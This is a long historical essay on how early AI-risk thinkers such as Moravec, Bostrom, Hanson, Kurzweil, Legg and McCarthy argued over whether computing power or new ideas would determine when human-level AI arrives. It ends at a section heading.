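# Computing power or new ideas: how early AI risk thinkers argued about when human-level AI would arrive

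## What the dispute was about and who took part

From the late 1990s to about 2012, a small circle of philosophers, programmers, economists and futurists argued about when human-level AI would arrive, meaning software that could do roughly the whole range of intellectual work a person can do. Most of them came to believe that such software could be dangerous, and its arrival date would determine how long people had to prepare. They mostly agreed that computers would keep getting faster. They disagreed about whether faster computers would be enough to produce human-level AI, or whether it also required new scientific ideas whose discovery nobody could schedule.

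### AI around 2000

By the late 1990s, programs could do some difficult tasks well. In 1996, a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on an ordinary computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. In May 1997, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The roboticist Hans Moravec described both results in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), along with software that read handwriting for the Post Office, took dictation and steered vehicles along roads. Other programs detected financial fraud and adjusted factory schedules.

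None of these programs could hold an ordinary conversation. In American Heritage (2001), a former judge of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, recalled always being able to tell within a couple of questions whether a person or a program was answering. When the judge asked one program how it felt about declawing cats, it asked about the judge's childhood pets. When the judge pressed the point, it said that guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers. Little had changed by 2005, when Boyd's *Winning car needs no driver* reported that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had said no program yet had the resourcefulness of a two-year-old.

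These systems lacked breadth. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, called them "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, and complained that nearly the whole field now worked on nothing else. The field had started out with larger aims. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, another founder, promised that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Minsky said in 1967 that most of the problem would be solved within a generation. Then researchers ran into dead ends, and by 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Military-related funding fell sharply after the Vietnam war, and researchers narrowed their goals to areas like vision, or to "expert systems" that advised on one subject, such as medical diagnosis. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described the change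 as a shift from general-purpose programs to specialised "performance programs", and thought the field was about to reverse it.

If AI researchers were returning to the goal of human-level AI, they were hesitant about it. Alan Mackworth, president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, told Boyd that after the early optimism "people were embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers". Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that work on general intelligence had gained the same reputation as work on perpetual motion machines. According to Moravec, many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and found a few centuries more believable.

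The philosopher Nick Bostrom acknowledged the field's embarrassing record but argued in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000) that past failures are poor grounds for concluding that AI is impossible or thousands of years away. Anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI, he argued, is also making a large assumption. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the question open and gives no date. Most AI researchers were reluctant to offer one, and the argument over dates went on largely outside AI departments.

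### The people and the places

Much of the dispute began on the Extropians mailing list of the Extropy Institute, a Californian group of technological optimists that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992. The list became a meeting place for people interested in transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. The postings varied in quality, as Bostrom (2005) conceded in *A history of transhumanist thought*, but the best were in some respects well ahead of anything in print. Bostrom remembered Anders Sandberg, later a neuroscience student in Sweden, and Robin Hanson among the regulars of the mid-1990s. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who, according to his page, *Robin D. Hanson*, also spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists Minsky,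 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, among the notable members.

In early 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give these ideas a more academic form. The association published the *Journal of Transhumanism*, whose first volume contained Moravec's paper on computers and the brain. Bostrom's *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998) went out to the Extropians list on 23 March, with Moravec's abstract and an invitation to forward the message. The circle was very small, and in his own papers on the timing of AI Bostrom thanks Hanson, Sandberg and another Extropian, the programmer Hal Finney, for their comments.

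Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to MIRI's own history, the founders' goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky decided that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem, and the institute changed course. Some of these people were therefore interested in when such AI would arrive before they came to fear it.

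Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, according to the institute's *FHI Final Report*. Its first funding came from what was then the James Martin 21st Century School, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg joined the institute, and Hanson became a research associate. Overcoming Bias, a group blog about correcting one's own prejudices, started in November 2006. According to the blog's *About* page, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of it until Yudkowsky left in early 2009 for a sister site, Less Wrong.

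In October 2010, Sandberg and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute gave a talk on the question at ECAP10, the eighth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, in Munich. They set out the argument from computing power in numbered steps and asked what would follow if its weakest step failed.

### Hardware, software and the units

Bostrom's 2000 paper listed three things that an artificial intelligence needs: hardware, software, and input and output devices such as cameras and robotic arms. He set the devices aside because they already existed. Hardware is the physical computer, and its speed was what mattered in this debate. Software is the program, but the participants also used the word to include the knowledge of how to write it. The distinction mattered because hardware had a long, regular record that people could extrapolate, and software had no such record. Bostrom wrote that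 the software problem was harder to analyse rigorously.

Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used ops, or operations per second, and in this debate 1 MIPS counts as a million ops. A good personal computer in 2000 ran at about 1,000 MIPS, or 10^9 ops. The estimates Bostrom used put brain-equivalent computing, the speed thought sufficient to do what a human brain does, between 10^14 and 10^17 ops. The personal computer was too slow by a factor of at least a hundred thousand, and perhaps a hundred million.

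Moore's law was expected to close that gap. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Neither statement is about speed or price. Bostrom pointed out the ambiguity and proposed reserving the name for a slightly different claim, that computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar grows exponentially. This report uses the term in that sense, with a doubling time of one to two years. A thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, or ten to twenty years, and the trend is not guaranteed to last that long, since it is, as Bostrom said, an observed regularity and not a law.

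### The intelligence explosion

The circle cared about human-level AI chiefly because of what might follow it. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first of these machines within the twentieth century.

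Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gave the idea its popular name. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, presented the paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technical progress and people's old models of the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

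Good's argument gives a reason why a machine might improve its successors, but it does not establish how fast or for how long. Bostrom pointed out in 2000 that AI research might have its own easy improvements, and that once machines had made them, each further improvement could get harder. But he also observed that a human-level program would get faster on better hardware even if nobody improved the program itself. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, the program would think more than a hundred times as fast after fourteen years.

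### The hardware argument

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post from the day after the Munich talk, reduced the case for an early date to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Moore's law will lead to cheap processors with human-level power by, for example, 2040.
2. Once such processors are cheap, human-level AI will follow within 30 years.
3. Human-level AI will in turn set off an intelligence explosion.
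4. Therefore, an intelligence explosion will happen by 2070.

Sandberg listed Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and James Martin, after whom the Oxford school was named, as people who had used variants of this argument. The dates are illustrative, and Moravec himself expected cheap brain-equivalent machines in the 2020s, well before 2040. Since 2040 plus 30 years is already 2070, the explosion in premise 3 has to follow almost at once. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), the conference paper itself, gives a more cautious version, in which cheap hardware arrives "within the next several decades", the software probably follows within two decades, and the conclusion is only that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. This version credits Vinge in place of Martin.

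Sandberg found the first premise pretty plausible, but some people doubted it. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten orders of magnitude short. Sandberg rated the third premise moderately plausible because people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research.

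Critics usually attacked the second premise. Sandberg cited three of them, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers, and summarized the objection by saying that having amazing hardware does not tell anyone how to run an AI on it. The premise also gives a waiting time, thirty years or twenty, without specifying what happens during the wait. Somebody has to find out how to write the program, so the premise needs a reason to think that cheap machines would lead them to do so on schedule, and a trend in chip prices cannot supply one.

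Four views developed around this gap. The first is that hardware determines when AI arrives, because researchers will find adequate software fairly soon once machines are fast and cheap enough. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* includes Moravec's statement of this view, that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". The second is that the date depends on ideas, because AI needs conceptual discoveries that more computing does not reliably bring. The third is that hardware can substitute for ideas, because people with more computing power can build an AI with less understanding, by using search or simulation where they cannot design. The fourth is that if the ideas come late, AI will arrive suddenly, because a breakthrough long after brain-equivalent computing could run on a great deal of spare hardware.

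One person can hold more than one of these four views. The last is conditional, so someone can accept it without having an opinion about whether the ideas will come late. Shulman and Sandberg argued this way, working out what each side should expect if that side was right. Someone can also believe that ideas are the obstacle and that computing power can sometimes replace them.

Vinge, for example, combined these views. He based his dates largely on the hardware trend, and thought it was probably foolish to expect a human-equivalent machine before computers were as powerful as a brain. But he expected devising the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so that self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He thought the event would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers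 who brought it about. He imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models had been catatonic and that the team had only been tweaking some parameters.

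## The case that computing power sets the date

The roboticist Hans Moravec came to think that hardware sets the pace of AI from watching what faster machines let robots do. With 1 MIPS, a vision program could follow a white line. With 10 MIPS it could track a patch of grey, as smart bombs do, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Finding objects in clutter would take about 10,000 MIPS. Moravec based this estimate on programs that already did it in about an hour on 10-MIPS machines. Only speed was missing, since the same programs would finish in under four seconds on a machine a thousand times faster.

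Moravec argued that the rest of intelligence would follow the same pattern. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, wrote that the argument had made him seriously consider expecting AI much sooner. He also complained that Moravec had not tried to answer the obvious objections, and the two argued about them for ten days in March 1998.

### How much computing a brain does

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood what it does unusually well, and robot vision programs did something similar. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The rest is multiplication:

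- 100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, noted that this estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. The estimate is for an efficient program that does the same job as a group of about a thousand neurons without simulating them. Someone has to know how to write that program, so the hardware estimate assumes some progress in software. Bostrom wrote that unless researchers could work out these shortcuts one module at a time, they might find them only after building a human-level AI without them, which would take more computing power.

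The method has the advantage of needing no theory of what happens inside a neuron. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, objected that tiny structures in neurons called microtubules might do much of the brain's computing, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from what a whole retina achieves, so the comparison already included whatever its neurons do internally.

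Multiplying by 100,000 is harder to defend, because it assumes that brain tissue does as much computing as the same amount of retina. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article from the following year, Moravec redid this step by weight. He now said that only a tenth of a millimetre of the retina's thickness processes images, and that the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer. He rounded the answer to the same 100 million MIPS.

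Anders Sandberg, in the 1998 commentary, doubted that the retina was typical. It is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute more. Sandberg also wanted to compare neurons instead of volumes. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, so the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small, but this was a mistake. The smaller ratio lowers the brain estimate to 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS, so on Sandberg's numbers Moravec's figure was ten to a hundred times too large.

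Moravec did not mention the slip. He defended using volume by arguing that two small neurons can evolve from the same resources as one large one. He also admitted that an estimate based on the retina could be too high or too low. Because the retina has to be thin and vision matters so much, it may have evolved to fit in more computing than ordinary brain tissue. But the need to stay transparent may have ruled out better designs.

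Sandberg's other estimate was higher than Moravec's. He treated the cortex as about 10^8 columns of neurons, each linked to one per cent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10^10 MIPS, or 10^16 operations per second. Moravec replied that counting signals is a poor measure of computing, because the same number of signals can accomplish much more in one structure than in another.

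Bostrom also counted signals, but to get an upper limit. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and gave the result as 10^17 ops, though the exact product is 2.5 × 10^17. He thought the true figure could be far lower, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. In a 2005 postscript, he added that work on early auditory processing had produced an estimate of 10^14 ops for the whole brain, the same as Moravec's. Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated that it would take 10^16 ops to reproduce what each region of the brain does and 10^19 to model every neuron and connection in detail.

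People who agreed about Moore's law could disagree a thousandfold or more about the brain's computing power and still give dates within about twenty years of each other, because a thousandfold increase takes only ten doublings. Bostrom calculated that the best supercomputers would reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024.

### When the machines would be cheap

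In 1998 the largest supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS, which by Moravec's estimate put them within a factor of a hundred of a human brain. He did not expect anyone to use them, or their successors, for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars, they were needed for physical simulations that nothing cheaper could run, and human minds were already plentiful. He thought a humanlike machine would make economic sense when its computer cost about $1,000. His forecast therefore depended on the price of computing power, so the absence of human-level AI when a supercomputer passed 10^14 ops in 2005 did not contradict it.

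The commentator David Villa asked why not spend the money anyway, since a machine slightly better than a person might start an intelligence explosion. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that no funder thought it plausible enough. Computing power increases only in proportion to the money spent on it, but it grows exponentially for free if one waits. He was content to spend his time "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

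In 1998, AI programs ran on about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings. If computing power doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was then doing, machines that fast would arrive around 2016. A doubling time of 18 months gives 2024, and two years gives 2033. Moravec himself forecast that home computers would reach that speed before 2030. Kurzweil, who assumed that growth would keep speeding up, expected his larger figure of 10^16 operations per second to cost $1,000 around 2023.

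Moravec had a good reply to people who thought the trend was about to end, which was that similar predictions had already failed. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were approaching three micrometres, experienced engineers listed reasons why they could not shrink much further. Chips then improved faster than ever, partly because research laboratories already had solutions that the industry had not yet needed. By 1996 similar warnings were appearing in newspapers. Bostrom was more careful and trusted Moore's law for only about fifteen years. Beyond that, he said, one could only ask what was physically possible, which does not show when it will happen. Counting from 1997, those fifteen years end in 2012, before the trend would reach his higher estimate of the brain's computing power.

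### Deep Blue as a check on the estimate

If Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain is about right, a machine that matches a person at something hard should perhaps need a comparable amount of computing power. Moravec tested this with chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was doing the work of a computer with about 3 million MIPS, although most of that came from chips that could only do chess. This is one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, whose brain did not evolve for chess, could apply it to the game with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took Kasparov's close match with Deep Blue as support for the estimate.

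This is a weak check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The figure of one thirtieth is Deep Blue's power divided by Moravec's estimate of the brain's power. Had Moravec believed Bostrom's 10^17 ops, he would have got an efficiency of about one part in thirty thousand, and he could have said that people are bad at chess. He already put human efficiency at arithmetic much lower, at less than one part in a hundred trillion, because he reckoned a person's general-purpose calculating ability was below a millionth of a MIPS. If human efficiency can vary that much between tasks, we cannot work out the brain's power from a single chess match.

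### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec also had to explain why AI had made so little progress while computers improved so much. He argued that AI researchers had not had the improved computers. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly what he thought an insect had.

One cause was that researchers had less money per machine with each generation of computers, even though each generation gave more for the money. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, described them using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Habit also played a part. Moravec wrote in the commentary that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had not believed more power was necessary,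 and that generations of students had picked up this attitude.

After 1990, the computers used for AI could hardly get any cheaper, so they got faster instead. AI programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and in those years programs for reading, dictation and driving began to work. Chess programs fit this pattern too. They ran on computer companies' best machines, lent for publicity, and kept improving through the decades when other AI programs had little computing power.

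More power also changed what kind of program worked. When common computers reached 10 MIPS, text-reading programs used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best soon learned everything that way. Moravec expected learning to matter more and more. He suggested that factories might train robots on computers a thousand times as powerful as those the robots would carry, then copy the results into each robot. In today's terms, he was distinguishing training compute (the computing used to produce a trained system) from running compute (the computing used to operate it). His figure of 100 million MIPS refers to running compute.

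Bostrom accepted this history, and it gave him a reason to discount AI's past failures, since slow hardware had caused them and hardware was getting faster. His reasoning is partly right, because if the brain estimate is anywhere near correct, no program could have reached human level on 1 MIPS. But the same researchers might still have failed with faster machines, and Hanson pressed this objection.

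### Hanson's questions

Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to matter. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, the field could speed up by firing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the best machine any researcher had, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had used more than 1 MIPS, but Hanson thought that some had used the Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer.

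On a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a computer with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS. He also calculated that concentrating all the equipment at one per cent of the sites would have put them about seven years ahead, but he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, those sites would come out ahead even after the cut, and asked whether he endorsed the plan.

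Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers 100 teraops overnight. That is 10^14 operations per second, his estimate for a human brain, so he was accepting that brain-equivalent computing would not produce AI by itself. He still thought computing power was the pacing factor under the conditions of the time, and a few days later he sent a simple model to show what he meant.

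In Moravec's model, a researcher and a basic workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. He then varied the number of researchers fired, giving their computing budget to those who remained. The last column, which multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years, is not in his model.

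| Researchers | Computing power each | Year AI arrives | Researcher-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | 14 | 140 |

In the model, firing 99 per cent of the field brings AI forward by only six years, and the ten researchers who remain have to make every necessary discovery in less than a hundredth of the working time. Moravec did not believe they could, because many contributions depend on luck, and luck, he wrote, depends on having enough lottery tickets. But the model's dates depend entirely on the hardware, and it treats the discoveries only as a condition that the researchers must meet. Hanson replied that a complete model would need to include how many trials AI takes and how the rate of successful trials depends on both people and machines. He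 added that if extra people never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap.

Hanson also questioned Moravec's evidence, which came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. He said that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need so much processing. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, progress in vision is weak evidence about progress in the rest of AI.

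This seems the most damaging point in the exchange. Faster hardware was sure to help with finding objects in clutter, since a slow program could already do it, but no program could hold a conversation, however long it ran.

Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a giant mistake in trying to copy only conscious thought. Most intelligence is unconscious, he said, and needs teraops of processing as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether the knowledge would arrive as fast as the hardware. Moravec mostly hoped that a commercial robot industry would grow large enough to accumulate it, and also argued that evolution had done so in a limited number of trials.

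Later testimony suggests that the answer to Hanson depends on the period. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), recalled that in about 2011 progress seemed limited mainly by algorithms, and he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. After GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, he knew exactly what to do with one. This is one person's memory, but 2011 was two decades after Moravec's freeze had ended.

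In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that if computing power were not enough, people would eventually find particular skills that robots could not acquire even on computers as powerful as a whole brain. He set no time limit for finding them, so his claim is hard to disprove. His nearer forecasts are easier to check. He expected that by 2010, robots as big as people, with lizard-like minds of 5,000 MIPS, would be able to do almost any simple chore. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, put a personal computer with two good graphics cards at around 10^13 operations a second, about two thousand times the power Moravec had specified, but the robots did not appear. Moravec expected human-level robots by 2040, which allowed ten years or more between the cheap hardware and the finished machine.

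### Why the software would follow

Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, told Moravec in the commentary that speed was only one necessary condition. A project to build "fifth generation" computers had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, but it had achieved little. Researchers still did not know how to represent complex knowledge or give a program common sense. Moravec answered that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed. He said a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain.

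Bostrom's more detailed answer was to get the software by finding out how the brain learns and having a computer learn the same way, as a child does. This would be hopeless if every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, so he looked for evidence that abilities don't depend on such circuits. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, the cortex became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Children can often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over.

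The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species. Bostrom inferred that it is a general-purpose learner that may use as few as two or three learning rules. This fits Moravec's point that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons.

Whales and dolphins are a difficulty for this argument because they have larger cortices than people but no abstract language. Bostrom thought a few simple differences could explain this, because human intelligence evolved too quickly for evolution to have built in much that was new. He made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

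Bostrom's evidence is good, but it concerns how much there is to discover, not how long that will take, and scientists can spend a long time looking for a short rule. He also underestimated backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks. He thought it worked well only up to a few thousand neurons, but researchers have since used it to train far larger networks. In a March 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only meant to set out the case for early superintelligence and that, all things considered, he thought superintelligence had less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033.

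Kurzweil also expected the software to come from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that useful models soon followed the data. He expected a computer to pass for human in conversation by 2029. AI Impacts noted that he argued for fast software progress without measuring it in years, so his argument cannot establish that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

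Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave a reason to expect growth in computing power to lead to new algorithms. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview, he traced his forecast to reading an earlier book by Kurzweil in about 2001. He reasoned that if computing power and data both grow exponentially, an algorithm that can use them becomes more valuable every year, so more people will look for one. Any success then makes computing power and data more valuable, which attracts more investment. He also expected that in the 2020s it would become possible to train a system on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

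This is probably the best version of the hardware argument, because it covers what happens after machines become cheap but before human-level AI arrives. It still relies on the search succeeding. The writer Gwern regards GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence that Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil were right, though it came long after their forecasts.

In a post at the end of 2009, Legg predicted that supercomputers would reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported a talk that Legg had given in London that October. Besides hardware, Legg assumed that powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward would be in place by the early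 2020s.

Legg was optimistic about reward learning, which neuroscientists told him they already understood in outline. He called the cortex the "really tough nut" and doubted that neuroscientists would be much help with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine-learning researchers would find a substitute for it within ten years. His most likely date for human-level AI was 2025, his average was 2028, and he gave a 90 per cent probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He repeated the 2025 and 2028 figures at the end of 2011.

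Carl Shulman asked in the comments how Legg could be so confident when people with similar knowledge disagreed, and named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he admitted they were probably not a representative group.

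## The case that AI waits for ideas nobody can schedule

Moravec blamed John McCarthy for AI researchers' indifference to faster computers, but nearly a decade later McCarthy had not changed his mind. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most AI researchers believed human-level AI required new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive.

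Critics of the hardware argument tended to treat three claims as one: that machines were already fast enough and only ideas were missing, that software does not improve the way hardware does, and that discoveries come at unpredictable times. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, if software improved slowly but steadily, someone could plot its progress and predict when human-level AI would arrive. An unpredictable discovery could also require much faster machines than anyone had.

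### Whether the machines were already fast enough

McCarthy pointed out that programs could do some things that children do not usually learn until they are teenagers, but not some things that two-year-olds do. He thought that programs had plenty of speed and memory, and could do whatever their designers understood well enough to write down. Moravec explained the same pattern by arguing that the things a two-year-old does without thinking take far more computing than the things a teenager learns at school. The pattern fits both explanations, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

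McCarthy also held, as a general rule, that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as a person, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. His main example was chess. People divide a position into parts, analyse each part and work out how the parts affect one another. Chess programs looked at the whole position and made up for the missing skill with more computation, many millions of times more in Deep Blue's case. In the board game Go, where dividing the position matters more, programs still played very badly. McCarthy complained that chess programmers had stopped doing science and started competing, as if geneticists had spent the years after 1910 racing fruit flies.

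Moravec had estimated Deep Blue's computing power at about 3 million MIPS. If that was millions of times more than the game required, a good enough program could play at Kasparov's level on about 1 MIPS, roughly what AI researchers had in the 1970s. McCarthy's views are therefore consistent, but he had no such program. His rule assumes that an efficient method exists for every task people do easily. A grandmaster consciously considers few moves, but nobody knew how much unconscious computing went into choosing them.

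Markoff (2016) reported in the New York Times that in the early 1960s McCarthy told the Pentagon, which was funding the work, that human-level AI would take a decade. By 1974, McCarthy was writing that nobody could estimate how far off it was, because it almost certainly needed conceptual breakthroughs first.

### Whether software improves like hardware

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, accepted the hardware trend. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But the software embarrassed him. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was much faster in every respect, but he had to leave it indexing overnight.

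Lanier gave several reasons for this. Many algorithms take much more than twice as long when a problem doubles in size. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read disks. Large programs also accumulate old code whose parts do not quite fit together, and a small mistake can stop the whole program. Programmers could have tidied this code, but they were hurrying to release new versions for each generation of chips. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

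The laptop is a weak example, because the new disk held far more to index. Lanier also conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved. But his main point, that a faster chip does not make anyone better at writing programs, still holds.

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that software was also improving exponentially, though more slowly than hardware. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every year. He said that three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If four people could do in three months what had taken twelve people a year, productivity had risen twelvefold in 25 years, which means it doubled about every seven years.

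Kurzweil's experience roughly fits his estimate, but the estimate also gives Lanier's argument considerable support. Over thirty years, it implies a 32-fold improvement in programming and a billionfold improvement in hardware. It also measures how fast programmers build things they already know how to build. Kurzweil's other example was speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words and took three hours to train. By 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words and took five minutes to train. The later program ran on much faster computers, so the comparison doesn't isolate improvements in software either.

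Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain research rather than ordinary programming, around 2030, ten years after the hardware. Lloyd Watts, a hearing researcher, had already modelled more than a dozen brain regions and used the models to pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil considered thirty years a conservative estimate for modelling all of the brain's several hundred regions in detail. He compared neuroscientists who doubted this to the biochemists of 1985, who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and expected the rest to take centuries.

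The comparison with the genome is imperfect because biochemists knew roughly how long the genome was and could work out how much remained, whereas neuroscientists didn't know how many principles of the brain there were to discover.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in Technology Review in October 2011 that the remaining work would grow as scientists made progress, because each advance in understanding the brain reveals more complexity. They called this the "complexity brake." AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that to get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all of these unlikely by 2045. Brain science had advanced irregularly, through discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself. Even a detailed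 scan would not be enough to duplicate the brain, because a working copy also requires knowing how the scanned parts behave.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored Kurzweil's 2005 book, written to answer objections such as "software is stuck in the mud". *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, a discussion on Less Wrong, also criticized Allen for concentrating too much on replicating human intelligence. This criticism is only partly fair, since Allen had considered building AI from scratch and thought the complexity brake applied there too.

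AI Impacts identified a more serious gap in Allen's argument. He said that progress was slow and that there was far to go, but he had no measure of either, and without measurements nobody can tell whether the work will take until 2045 or 2245. According to AI Impacts, Allen and Kurzweil disagreed mainly about how fast the relevant understanding was growing, and neither had a way to measure it.

### How far away the ideas seemed

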